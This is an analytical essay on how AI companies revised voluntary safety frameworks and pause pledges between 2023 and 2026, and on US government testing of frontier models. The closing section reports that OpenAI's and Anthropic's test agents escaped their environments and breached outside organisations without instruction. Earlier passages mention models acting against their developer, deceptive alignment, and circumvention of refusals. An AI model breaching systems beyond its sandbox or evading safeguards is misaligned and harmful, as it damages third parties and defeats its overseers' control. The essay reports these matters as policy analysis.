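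Karnofsky thinks achievable goals motivate staff better than impossible ones. He compares this to a runner chasing a personal best instead of a world record. If Anthropic misses a goal, the company is embarrassed, its leaders are annoyed and performance reviews reflect it. He concedes that this is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training.

Anthropic publishes **Risk Reports** every three to six months. They cover all of its public models and the riskier internal ones, and in them the company must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 70 pages to the possibility that Anthropic's models might act against the company, and includes Claude's review of that assessment.

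If a Risk Report relies partly on the argument that risk across the industry is high anyway and Anthropic adds little to it, the company must describe how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. These requirements keep part of METR's 2023 proposal, under which a company had to admit that it was proceeding under unsafe conditions.

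External review is the weakest of the new requirements. Anthropic must commission a review only if a report is so heavily redacted that the public cannot judge its conclusions and it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold. Anthropic's own officers, board or trustees decide whether the redactions go that far. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish their criticisms.

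Karnofsky writes that the trigger comes late because outside review is new and the stakes are high, since the company would struggle to rebut an unreasonable review without revealing secrets. He adds that the trigger should ideally come earlier, and that it doesn't partly because the team ran out of time to refine it. Version 3.2 partly addressed this by letting the trustees request a review at any time.

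### The promises that depend on competitors

What remains of the pause pledge is in Appendix A of the policy. It covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
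- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The list omits the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together at the frontier and at least one of Anthropic's competitors is careless. The first promise would not apply because Anthropic would have no clear lead, and the second would not apply because not all its competitors would be safe. Anthropic would then have no obligation to wait.

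OpenAI starts from a standard that it may lower, whereas Anthropic has no obligation to pause unless conditions among its rivals are favourable, and Anthropic decides whether the evidence is clear enough. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and rates both its benefits and its drawbacks as fairly low, because Anthropic can rarely know what safeguards its competitors have.

Some readers of version 3.0 evidently took the appendix to be a complete list of the circumstances in which Anthropic would pause. Version 3.1 made clear that the company can pause whenever it thinks fit, a freedom that reassures only people who already trust its judgement. The July text adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover.

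### A threshold that was hard to define

Anthropic rewrote the automated-research threshold twice within five months of version 3.0. The threshold determines when the company counts as having a highly capable model, and so when its strongest remaining promises apply.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier than doubling the rate of progress because progress also depends on computing power and other inputs. Version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so a model's "effective scale" grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

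Version 3.4 narrowed the definition again. It excluded the case where AI tools speed up research enormously but other sources of progress dry up, so that the overall pace stays level. Anthropic's reason was that this would give no strong grounds to expect further acceleration. The exclusion makes sense because the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, but it also means that Anthropic could depend heavily on AI to do its research and still be below the threshold.

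### Three accounts of why the pledge went

In its announcement, Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite and argues that together they made the old policy unworkable. The first is that its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than expected. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but a large laboratory trial had not shown that it was high. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to persuade them. The other two reasons are an "anti-regulatory political climate" and higher-level requirements that one company could hardly meet alone.

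Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy's introduction makes a similar argument, describing a collective action problem in which careless developers set the pace if careful ones stop.

Karnofsky ranks the reasons differently, writing that the revision was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws. He denies that a recent realisation about regulation prompted it, and says the poor prospects for sufficient rules were already known. His main complaint about the old policy is that it distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown with little public benefit, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them. He does not think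 the company made any unreasonable calls as a result.

These three accounts are compatible. A promise can be badly designed because it assumes that others will act, and that flaw becomes urgent when they do not. All three concern the period after Anthropic made the promise. The lack of regulation explains why the promise became untenable, but it does not show that Anthropic made the promise to prevent regulation.

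Anthropic says it originally hoped that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform AI laws. It also hoped that by the time AI models reached the policy's highest thresholds, it could work with governments on safeguards too hard for one company. This is anticipatory compliance in the sense of shaping rules and preparing for them. Forestalling rules would have been a strange aim, because Anthropic's plan needed governments to step in.

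A variation on the earlier model shows how a company that never feared regulation could still abandon a pledge when regulation became less likely. The numbers are again invented. Suppose that the pause pledge is worth 6 to a company. When a threshold arrives, honouring it will cost 2 if a law holds back every developer, but 12 if rivals can race ahead. With a chance p of such a law, the expected cost is

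2p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 10p.

The company keeps the pledge as long as the expected cost is no more than 6, which requires p to be at least 0.6. If p falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the expected cost rises from 5 to 10 and the company gives up the pledge. Here the company is counting on a law, and the loss L that regulation would cause does not appear in the calculation.

The retreat would look the same from outside whether Anthropic had feared regulation or counted on it, but its response to actual legislation should help show which. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and in November 2026 its chief executive published an outline of federal legislation with mandatory testing and limits on the pace of AI development. This fits a company that wanted rules for everyone. However, Anthropic also shared a draft bill with Congress that, according to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group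 Encode, would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic may want regulation and also want to write it itself.

### What the insiders' testimony can show

Karnofsky was closer to the decision than almost anyone, and his detailed account includes admissions that a writer trying only to protect Anthropic would have left out. He says that the old thresholds put pressure on risk assessments, that he would have designed a far less ambitious policy had he known how people would interpret it, and that he does not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of such a policy.

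His testimony is good evidence of what he thought and when. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened, so the change was not a hurried reaction to events in early 2026. The revocation could still have influenced him, since it had taken place only weeks before he began. But he had also joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main responsibility, which could explain the timing instead. His remark that regulation's poor prospects were old news fits either explanation, because the federal withdrawal was also old news by February 2026.

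He also explains only why Anthropic changed the policy in 2026, not whether it would have done so if Washington had passed a strong AI law in 2025. His other remarks suggest that it might not have needed to. He writes that a slowdown might have been a good idea if the company could have been sure the rest of the industry would behave similarly, and binding rules are the obvious way to provide that assurance.

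Company statements are even weaker evidence. Anthropic published its reasons on the day it weakened its most famous promise, and blaming rivals and an unhelpful government sounds better than citing a reluctance to lose money. Kaplan made his remark in an interview about the same news. The reasons may still be true, since the complaint about rivals is consistent with OpenAI's conduct and the complaint about Washington is consistent with the public record. But neither the post nor the interview shows how much each reason mattered when Anthropic's board approved the change.

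### The dispute with the Pentagon

On the day Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and gave him until the end of the week to allow the military to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products.

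Some observers wondered whether Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge to placate the government. The main evidence is the timing, since a company facing an ultimatum has reason to look less obstructive. Anthropic also blamed the political climate for the change.

The evidence against a direct link is stronger. Karnofsky had been working on the rewrite for a year. At least one goal in the new Roadmap was dated 19 February, five days before the meeting, although the disagreement with the Pentagon had been building before that. Dropping the pause pledge also did not give Hegseth anything he had asked for. The Pentagon objected to limits on how customers may use Claude, which Anthropic sets in its usage policy, while the Responsible Scaling Policy concerns catastrophic risks from the models themselves.

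Anthropic also held to its position on surveillance and weapons despite considerable harm to the company, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to appease the administration. Amodei later listed the clash among the decisions that he said show the company's principles. In both events, the administration regarded safety restrictions as obstacles. It directly pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and weapons, and it made the pause pledge harder to keep by declining to regulate the company's rivals.

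### The pledge's critics and defenders

Critics make a powerful argument that Anthropic removed the pledge shortly before it would have required something. The pledge had constrained the company little while the highest thresholds were distant. By 10 February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that it found it increasingly difficult to rule out even the lower of its two AI-research thresholds, and two weeks later it removed the pledge. A pledge to pause is meant for the time when pausing would hurt the company, so it isn't binding if the company can rewrite it then.

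In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by Zvi Mowshowitz, Calvin lists the change among decisions that he thinks make it unclear what Anthropic stands for, along with large purchases of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, on a public statement accusing Anthropic of having watered down its safety commitments. The statement appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's stock market debut, and has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. The Center led the statement, so the newsletter is an advocate's account, but it shows how much anger the change still caused nine months later.

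Dropping the pause pledge could also lead other companies to weaken their safeguards, if they follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic had argued that its policy would start a "race to the top" in which rivals copied its standards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, after which those companies became more interested in the practices. Anthropic can no longer use the pause pledge to influence rivals this way.

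Defenders of the change reply that the pledge would not have made the world safer. They argue that if Anthropic stopped and five other companies carried on, powerful AI would arrive at about the same time, and the most cautious developer would no longer be at the frontier to do safety research or influence policy. Amodei still describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Karnofsky adds that pausing alone, on ambiguous evidence, would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its competitors raise money.

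He also responds to some critics, who would have preferred that Anthropic wait until it was about to cross a threshold and then use the escape clause. He argues that this would have taught other developers that safety promises disappear as soon as they become inconvenient. He thought an early revision on principle would do less damage, though he grants that waiting would not obviously have been wrong.

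The defenders' best evidence came in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended share prospectus, filed on 10 November, in which Anthropic announced that it had met the automated-research threshold. The company based this on its expectations of future models and its rate of progress, since it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have crossed the threshold. Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would be more honest about its risks if admitting them did not trigger a pause, and here it made such an admission voluntarily and early, in a document for investors.

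The announcement also strengthens the critics' case. Less than nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic came very close to the point at which, by Karnofsky's account, the old policy would have required it to pause or slow down. The old rule might not have applied, because it depended on what a model could do and no released model had yet qualified. The company did slow down in some ways that autumn, including delaying its next training run by six weeks, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported, but it chose those measures itself.

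The distinction between the company's progress and any particular model also affects the remaining promises. Anthropic must arrange an outside review only when a report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold. Its promise to delay if it has a clear lead applies when such a model exists or is imminent. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on models it had not yet released, so it could reasonably argue that neither promise had taken effect or that both soon would, and the policy lets the company decide.

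## Frameworks that other companies published or revised after the revocation

Anthropic and OpenAI loosened safety frameworks that they had first written while Biden was president. In the weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, seven other companies published their first frameworks. These new frameworks fit poorly with the threat explanation, which predicts few new safeguards after January 2025, but all seven companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which made the frameworks due by the Paris summit that February.

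### Which signatories published

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia joined later. METR keeps a public list of the companies' frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early copy lists eleven, and METR (2025) counted twelve in March, after Nvidia published its framework. In December METR still listed the same twelve.

| Outcome | Signatories | Number |
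|---|---|---|
| Framework before the revocation | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024), Naver and Magic (2024) | 5 |
| First framework by the Paris summit | Meta (3 February 2025), G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon (February 2025) | 5 |
| Only a draft by the summit | xAI (final version August 2025) | 1 |
| First framework after the summit | Nvidia (by March 2025) | 1 |
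| A related document only | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

Ten of the twenty signatories (50%) had a finished framework by the deadline, and twelve (60%) had one by the end of 2025. Of the original sixteen, which had almost nine months to prepare, nine (56%) met the deadline. IBM only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

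The figure is lower by a stricter count. The Midas Project (2025) checked the original sixteen companies in the week after the summit and found that ten, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise, which leaves six (38%) that had. It also found that the risk thresholds were vague, even at OpenAI and Microsoft.

Mistral, a French company, published no framework and so missed a deadline tied to a summit in Paris. G42 published one, but the Technology Innovation Institute, also from the United Arab Emirates, did not. None of the three Chinese signatories published one either (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). However, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments under a state-backed Chinese industry alliance in December 2024.

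The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, still found no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now called Z.ai) in evidence collected up to 3 June. Six months earlier, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had reported that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risks.

### Meta's two frameworks

Meta (2025) opens its first framework by linking it to the Seoul commitments. The company covers two areas of risk, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and describes scenarios that could lead to a catastrophe in each. In one, a model breaks into a fully patched company network from start to finish without human help. Meta then sorts its models into three levels:

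- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the scenarios, and Meta cannot prevent this. Meta stops development.
- **High:** the model would give significant help, but not enough to make a scenario possible. Meta does not release it.
- **Moderate:** the model would give no significant help. Meta can release it.

The word "uniquely" weakens these terms, although they look stricter than OpenAI's because Meta promises to stop outright at the top level. On an ordinary reading, a model does not uniquely enable an attack if a rival's public model already gives the same help. Meta also considers only outcomes that nobody could bring about with existing tools. A reckless release by another company could therefore move a Meta model out of the Critical level or remove a danger from the framework. This works much like OpenAI's competitor clause, but without OpenAI's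 conditions, such as publicly acknowledging the change.

If a model crossed the threshold, Meta would pause development while staff looked for other barriers between the scenario and an actual catastrophe. If they found any, Meta would add new scenarios to the framework and assess the model again. Reassessment makes sense because designing a pathogen is only one step towards an attack, and other steps may still be very hard. But the process also lets Meta respond to a crossed threshold by setting a higher one. Meta promised to secure a Critical model against theft only as far as this was technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

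Meta replaced this framework on 8 April 2026. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company made several of its terms stronger.

| Provision | February 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control | Tighter |
| Test for a dangerous model | It would "uniquely enable" a scenario | It would "substantially contribute" to one | Tighter |
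| Dangerous model without adequate safeguards | "Stop development" | Develop or deploy "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated" | Looser wording |
| Who approves a release | A leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk | Clearer |
| Public reporting | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release | Tighter |

Under the new test, a rival's release no longer excuses Meta's own model in the same way, because several models can each contribute substantially to an attack. Meta still compares each model with similar ones from other companies and may re-evaluate its safeguards as "industry practices evolve".

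The new wording on pausing is harder to judge. Read literally, it still requires Meta to wait until it has working safeguards, but it no longer describes this as stopping. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having "weakened or voided" their promises to pause unilaterally. Meta's rules now cover more models, but it has softened what it says will happen to them.

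Meta promised to publish its preparedness reports only "in a timely manner", which leaves room for a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It can also test a model on a limited percentage of users before publishing anything, provided it has done a preliminary assessment.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the framework together with the safety findings for Muse Spark, the first model Meta had tested under the new rules. It reported that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy needed to pose a loss-of-control risk. This may well be right, but because outsiders saw the rules and the first result at the same time, they could not tell whether Meta had written the rules with that model in mind.

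### xAI's draft and its final policy

xAI had only a draft by the Paris summit. It planned to finish the policy within three months, missed that date, and published the final version in August 2025. In July it had launched Grok 4, for which TIME could find no safety report. xAI therefore released its newest model when its only safety policy was an unfinished proposal.

The final version is unusual because it sets numerical conditions for releasing a model. In passages that METR quotes, xAI requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It also requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure.

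Unlike the vaguer terms of other companies, fixed numbers let an outsider tell whether a reported result passes, and they do not change when a rival releases something dangerous. These limits are lenient, though, because a model that lies in 49% of the MASK cases would pass.

The limit on weapons questions also says little about a persistent attacker. Suppose that each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer. Someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

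1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse some questions every time. But a rate measured on a fixed set of questions can look low even if a determined user would eventually get past the refusals.

METR finds that xAI's framework has terms for halting a release but none for halting development. Under the framework, the company "may" take emergency measures, including temporarily shutting down a system. The Future of Life Institute goes further, calling the thresholds "effectively non-binding" because it found no procedure connecting a breach to a decision about release. This seems slightly harsh, since xAI does describe them as criteria for deployment, but the criteria have little force if nobody is responsible for blocking a model that fails them.

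### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind published a revised version of its existing framework on 4 February 2025, six days before the summit and on the same day that Google removed the list of prohibited uses from its AI Principles. Google researcher Anca Dragan announced the revision in a post on X, reproduced by DevX, and wrote that it linked the company's critical capability levels to security measures and outlined an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with those of its developers.

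Google tightened its voluntary framework and dropped its voluntary weapons pledge on the same day, under the same government, so a weaker regulatory threat cannot explain both changes. The pledge had been keeping Google from possible contracts. The framework was little burden at the time, and other governments were expecting it that week.

In version 3.0, published in September 2025, Google added harmful manipulation and misalignment to the risks it tracks. For models that could dangerously speed up AI research, it now requires a safety case before large-scale use inside the company as well as before release. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

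Google's framework also has what amounts to a competitor clause. A model that has reached a critical level can still be acceptable for further development or release if its weights have the level of security Google recommends, or if Google judges their security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds that of "other models with similar capabilities". Unlike OpenAI, Google only has to match the other models' security, and the passage doesn't require it to tell anyone. If every leading developer adopted such a clause, they could all justify the same inadequate security by pointing to one another.

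METR's 2024 study found conditions for halting development and deployment in Google DeepMind's original framework. Version 3.0 instead gives examples of when Google would consider a model's risk acceptable, and only implies that Google would halt when it has no good reason to continue. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Google DeepMind "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments" and says it is unclear which body at the company could halt a release without the agreement of top executives.

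### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft made the plainest promise of any newcomer. If it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can. Amazon promised not to release a model above its thresholds without adequate safeguards, but did not promise to stop developing one. The halting terms METR quotes for the two companies make no exception for what rivals do.

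Neither company was leading in model capability in early 2025, so neither was likely to have to keep these promises soon. G42 was further behind. Its framework presumes that a G42 model is below the danger threshold if it scores lower on public benchmarks than another developer's model that an evaluation has already placed definitively below that threshold. This is a reasonable way for a small developer to save effort, but it also shows how little a company that is behind can have to do under a framework.

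### Why the companies published

The Seoul deadline best explains the publication dates. Five companies published their first frameworks, and xAI its draft, in the few days before the French summit. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* argued that the credibility of the summit series depended on participants keeping such promises, so companies had reason to expect that people would check. Competition would also lead companies to adopt safeguards in clusters, but it does not explain why these companies published that week, more than a year after Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs.

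All twelve companies on METR's list of published frameworks signed the Seoul commitments. METR built the list around those commitments, so it could have missed a company that hadn't signed, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, two prominent non-signatories, still had no framework in mid-2026. The closest thing to an exception is the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI in July 2025 as a model for developers to adopt.

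The deadline does not explain why eight signatories ignored it, apparently without penalty. According to METR's counts, no new company published a framework between March and December 2025. The threat explanation predicts this lack of new adoption once the older promises had fallen due, but the support is weak because the companies left on the list had already shown little interest in publishing.

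The frameworks also took little effort to write. METR's December 2025 study lists which elements appear in each of the twelve, and the elements that require the least effort are the most common.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
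| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The Seoul pause pledge covers both development and deployment, but METR counted only six companies with conditions for halting both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The count doesn't show how strong those conditions are, and it includes the version of OpenAI's framework that already had the competitor clause. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute judged that four of the six had weakened their pause pledges. It did not grade G42 or Microsoft.

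The earlier model shows why publishing a framework is weak evidence of a company's motives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a framework costs 1 to write and 0.5 a year to maintain while no model is near a threshold. Breaking a promise to two governments would cost 2 in bad press, and the threat term pL has fallen to 1. A company that gets no private benefit from the framework would still publish it, because the total benefit of 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 exceeds the cost of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. It would publish even if the threat fell to zero, because 2 exceeds 1.5. Once a model reaches a threshold and honouring the framework would cost 12 a year, the same company has a strong incentive to rewrite it.

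The strongest evidence of real motivation is that Google and Meta extended their frameworks after the deadline, but by then governments had begun to ask for much the same things. The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, lists loss of control and harmful manipulation among its four main risks, and Google added manipulation and misalignment to its framework two months later. Zhang and colleagues note that companies can use the code to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

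California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. Meta promised both kinds of report in April 2026. Its staff may have wanted to do this anyway, but these reports were no longer voluntary for a company that the law covers. Meta also promised to publish a document describing how its models should behave, and then to report how well they follow it. That promise is better evidence of Meta's motives because the SB 53 duties described here do not include it.

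The California law may have encouraged the softer wording on pauses. Since the start of 2026, it has required companies to comply with the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million. This gives companies a reason to promise only what they are certain to do. The fine is tiny for Meta or Google, so they probably worry more about a public finding that they broke the law.

### Having a framework and following it

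Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro seven weeks after revising its framework. Until it eventually published the dangerous-capability results, nobody outside the company could check whether it had followed its own rules. Google responded to the cyberattack alert as the framework intended.

Meta's first framework left outsiders with a similar problem, because the company published so little about Llama 4 two months later. Meta had planned to keep releasing model weights openly, and a developer cannot recall weights that other people have copied. Its judgement before each release therefore mattered more than that of a company that can withdraw a model, but Meta gave the public less information with which to assess that judgement.

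A company following its framework usually does nothing outsiders would notice until a model approaches a threshold. Up to mid-2026, the clearest cases of frameworks changing how companies released their models were Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 and OpenAI's decisions to treat models as High capability. Both companies adopted their first frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul deadline was set.

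## Government testing, security incidents and company pauses in 2026

A company that follows its own safety framework tests its own models and judges the results. Since August 2024, a small office in the US Commerce Department has also tested some of those models when developers chose to share them. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to participate after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and three more companies joined in May 2026.

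By then federal officials were interested in frontier models again, mainly because the models had become good at hacking. This partly reverses the test, because if federal pressure produces restraint, companies should have held back more as the pressure returned. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their training, and OpenAI shelved a model. But in the same months the companies disclosed that their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

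### Access agreements from 2024 to 2026

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the federal standards agency, after the 2023 order. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release. It would also work with them on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

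The companies appear to have signed partly because they expected regulation. NIST presented the agreements as building on Biden's order and the White House commitments, and 13 days later the Commerce Department proposed its mandatory reporting rule. A company that already shared its models with the department would have looked cooperative when the rule arrived. The companies could also benefit from the tests, because government staff can draw on classified knowledge about weapons. OpenAI later said that lacking such knowledge was an obstacle to studying nuclear risks.

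Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits.

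The tasks he gave the office departed less from its earlier work than his language did. The U.S. Department of Commerce kept it inside NIST and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also gave the office the new job of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Testing for the most serious misuse therefore continued under the new administration, but its focus was narrower and the office's name no longer included the word "safety".

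OpenAI and Anthropic could probably have let their agreements lapse at that point without annoying Secretary Lutnick, who had just promised them more freedom. They kept the agreements, which is some evidence that they valued the tests. But Lutnick had made the office the industry's main point of contact in the government, so companies had commercial and political reasons to stay on good terms with it.

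On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the office had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of advanced unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or missing safeguards, which let testers see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its refusals. An ordinary test of the finished product may not reveal this.

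The agreement went further than Google had gone a year earlier, when it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute only after releasing it to the public. Outside testing would be an even larger change for xAI, whose framework has little force. Adopting a new safeguard is normally good evidence of a company's own motives, but the timing weakens that evidence here. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering more oversight, including clearance of new models before release. The companies could not have negotiated three such agreements in a day, but they may well have known what officials were discussing.

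A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST said it had renegotiated the older partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Its announcement did not include the new terms, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the companies now share more or fewer models, or how long testers have them before release.

### The dropped draft and the June order

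Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models in late May 2026 and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony. He cancelled the signing after what Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes as an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on the American lead over China.

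Accounts differ on how strict the draft was. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a mandatory 90-day review before release and a formal power for the government to evaluate models. Lennett quotes the draft, in which developers "would be able to" give the government access for "up to 90 days", and reports that both versions ruled out compulsory licensing. The quoted text is better evidence than the summary, and it suggests that the draft allowed a longer access period than the signed order but didn't require developers to take part.

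Musk's part in this is consistent with xAI's agreement to government testing 16 days before Trump dropped the draft. A company can accept tests on terms it has negotiated and still oppose a presidential order that might become the norm for the whole industry. Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before companies can sell them, so executives had reason to wonder how long the review would stay voluntary.

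Trump signed the shorter version without a ceremony on 2 June. It is Executive Order 14409, and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out this process for frontier models:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
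2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for a new model. The phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that gave the government two days with a model would be within the framework. Under the text, the 30 days run up to the model's release to trusted partners, not to its public release as some news reports describe. The partner release could be weeks earlier, so a company that stages its launch would have to involve the government sooner.

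Biden's order required companies to report their test results but gave the government no right to examine their models. Trump's order invites companies to hand over their models but does not require anything of them. It is also narrower, because its benchmark covers only hacking, while Biden's reporting requirement also covered weapons of mass destruction and models that evade human control.

The order gave CAISI no role, although the office had been testing models for almost two years. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* reports that, according to a person familiar with the matter, officials told CAISI to take down its May announcement soon after the office published it, while the White House was working on the order. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne and a former Obama administration lawyer, said people would ask whether the office's role was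 "being reduced or simply redefined".

Critics disagreed about whether the order would change anything. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought open-ended orders like this one give officials more ways to control developers, and wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Events ten days later gave Thierer's view some support.

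### The shutdown of two Anthropic models

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the company had to switch off both models altogether that night. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a possible way round the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Its other models stayed available, and subscribers regained access to Fable 5 before mid-July.

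The June directive was the closest the federal government had come to compelling a frontier developer since January 2025, and it did not rely on a rule. Anthropic's published framework did not protect the company, though safeguards that were harder to bypass might have. The directive therefore gave every developer a reason to strengthen its protections against hacking, even though no law set a standard for them. The government acted in June because it thought some of Anthropic's limits were too easy to escape, but in February it had cut the company off for the opposite reason, its refusal to loosen limits on military use.

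### The July attack and the August pauses

The attack on Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations lasted three days in mid-July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Nobody had told the agents at either company to attack these targets, and the testing environments had failed to contain them.

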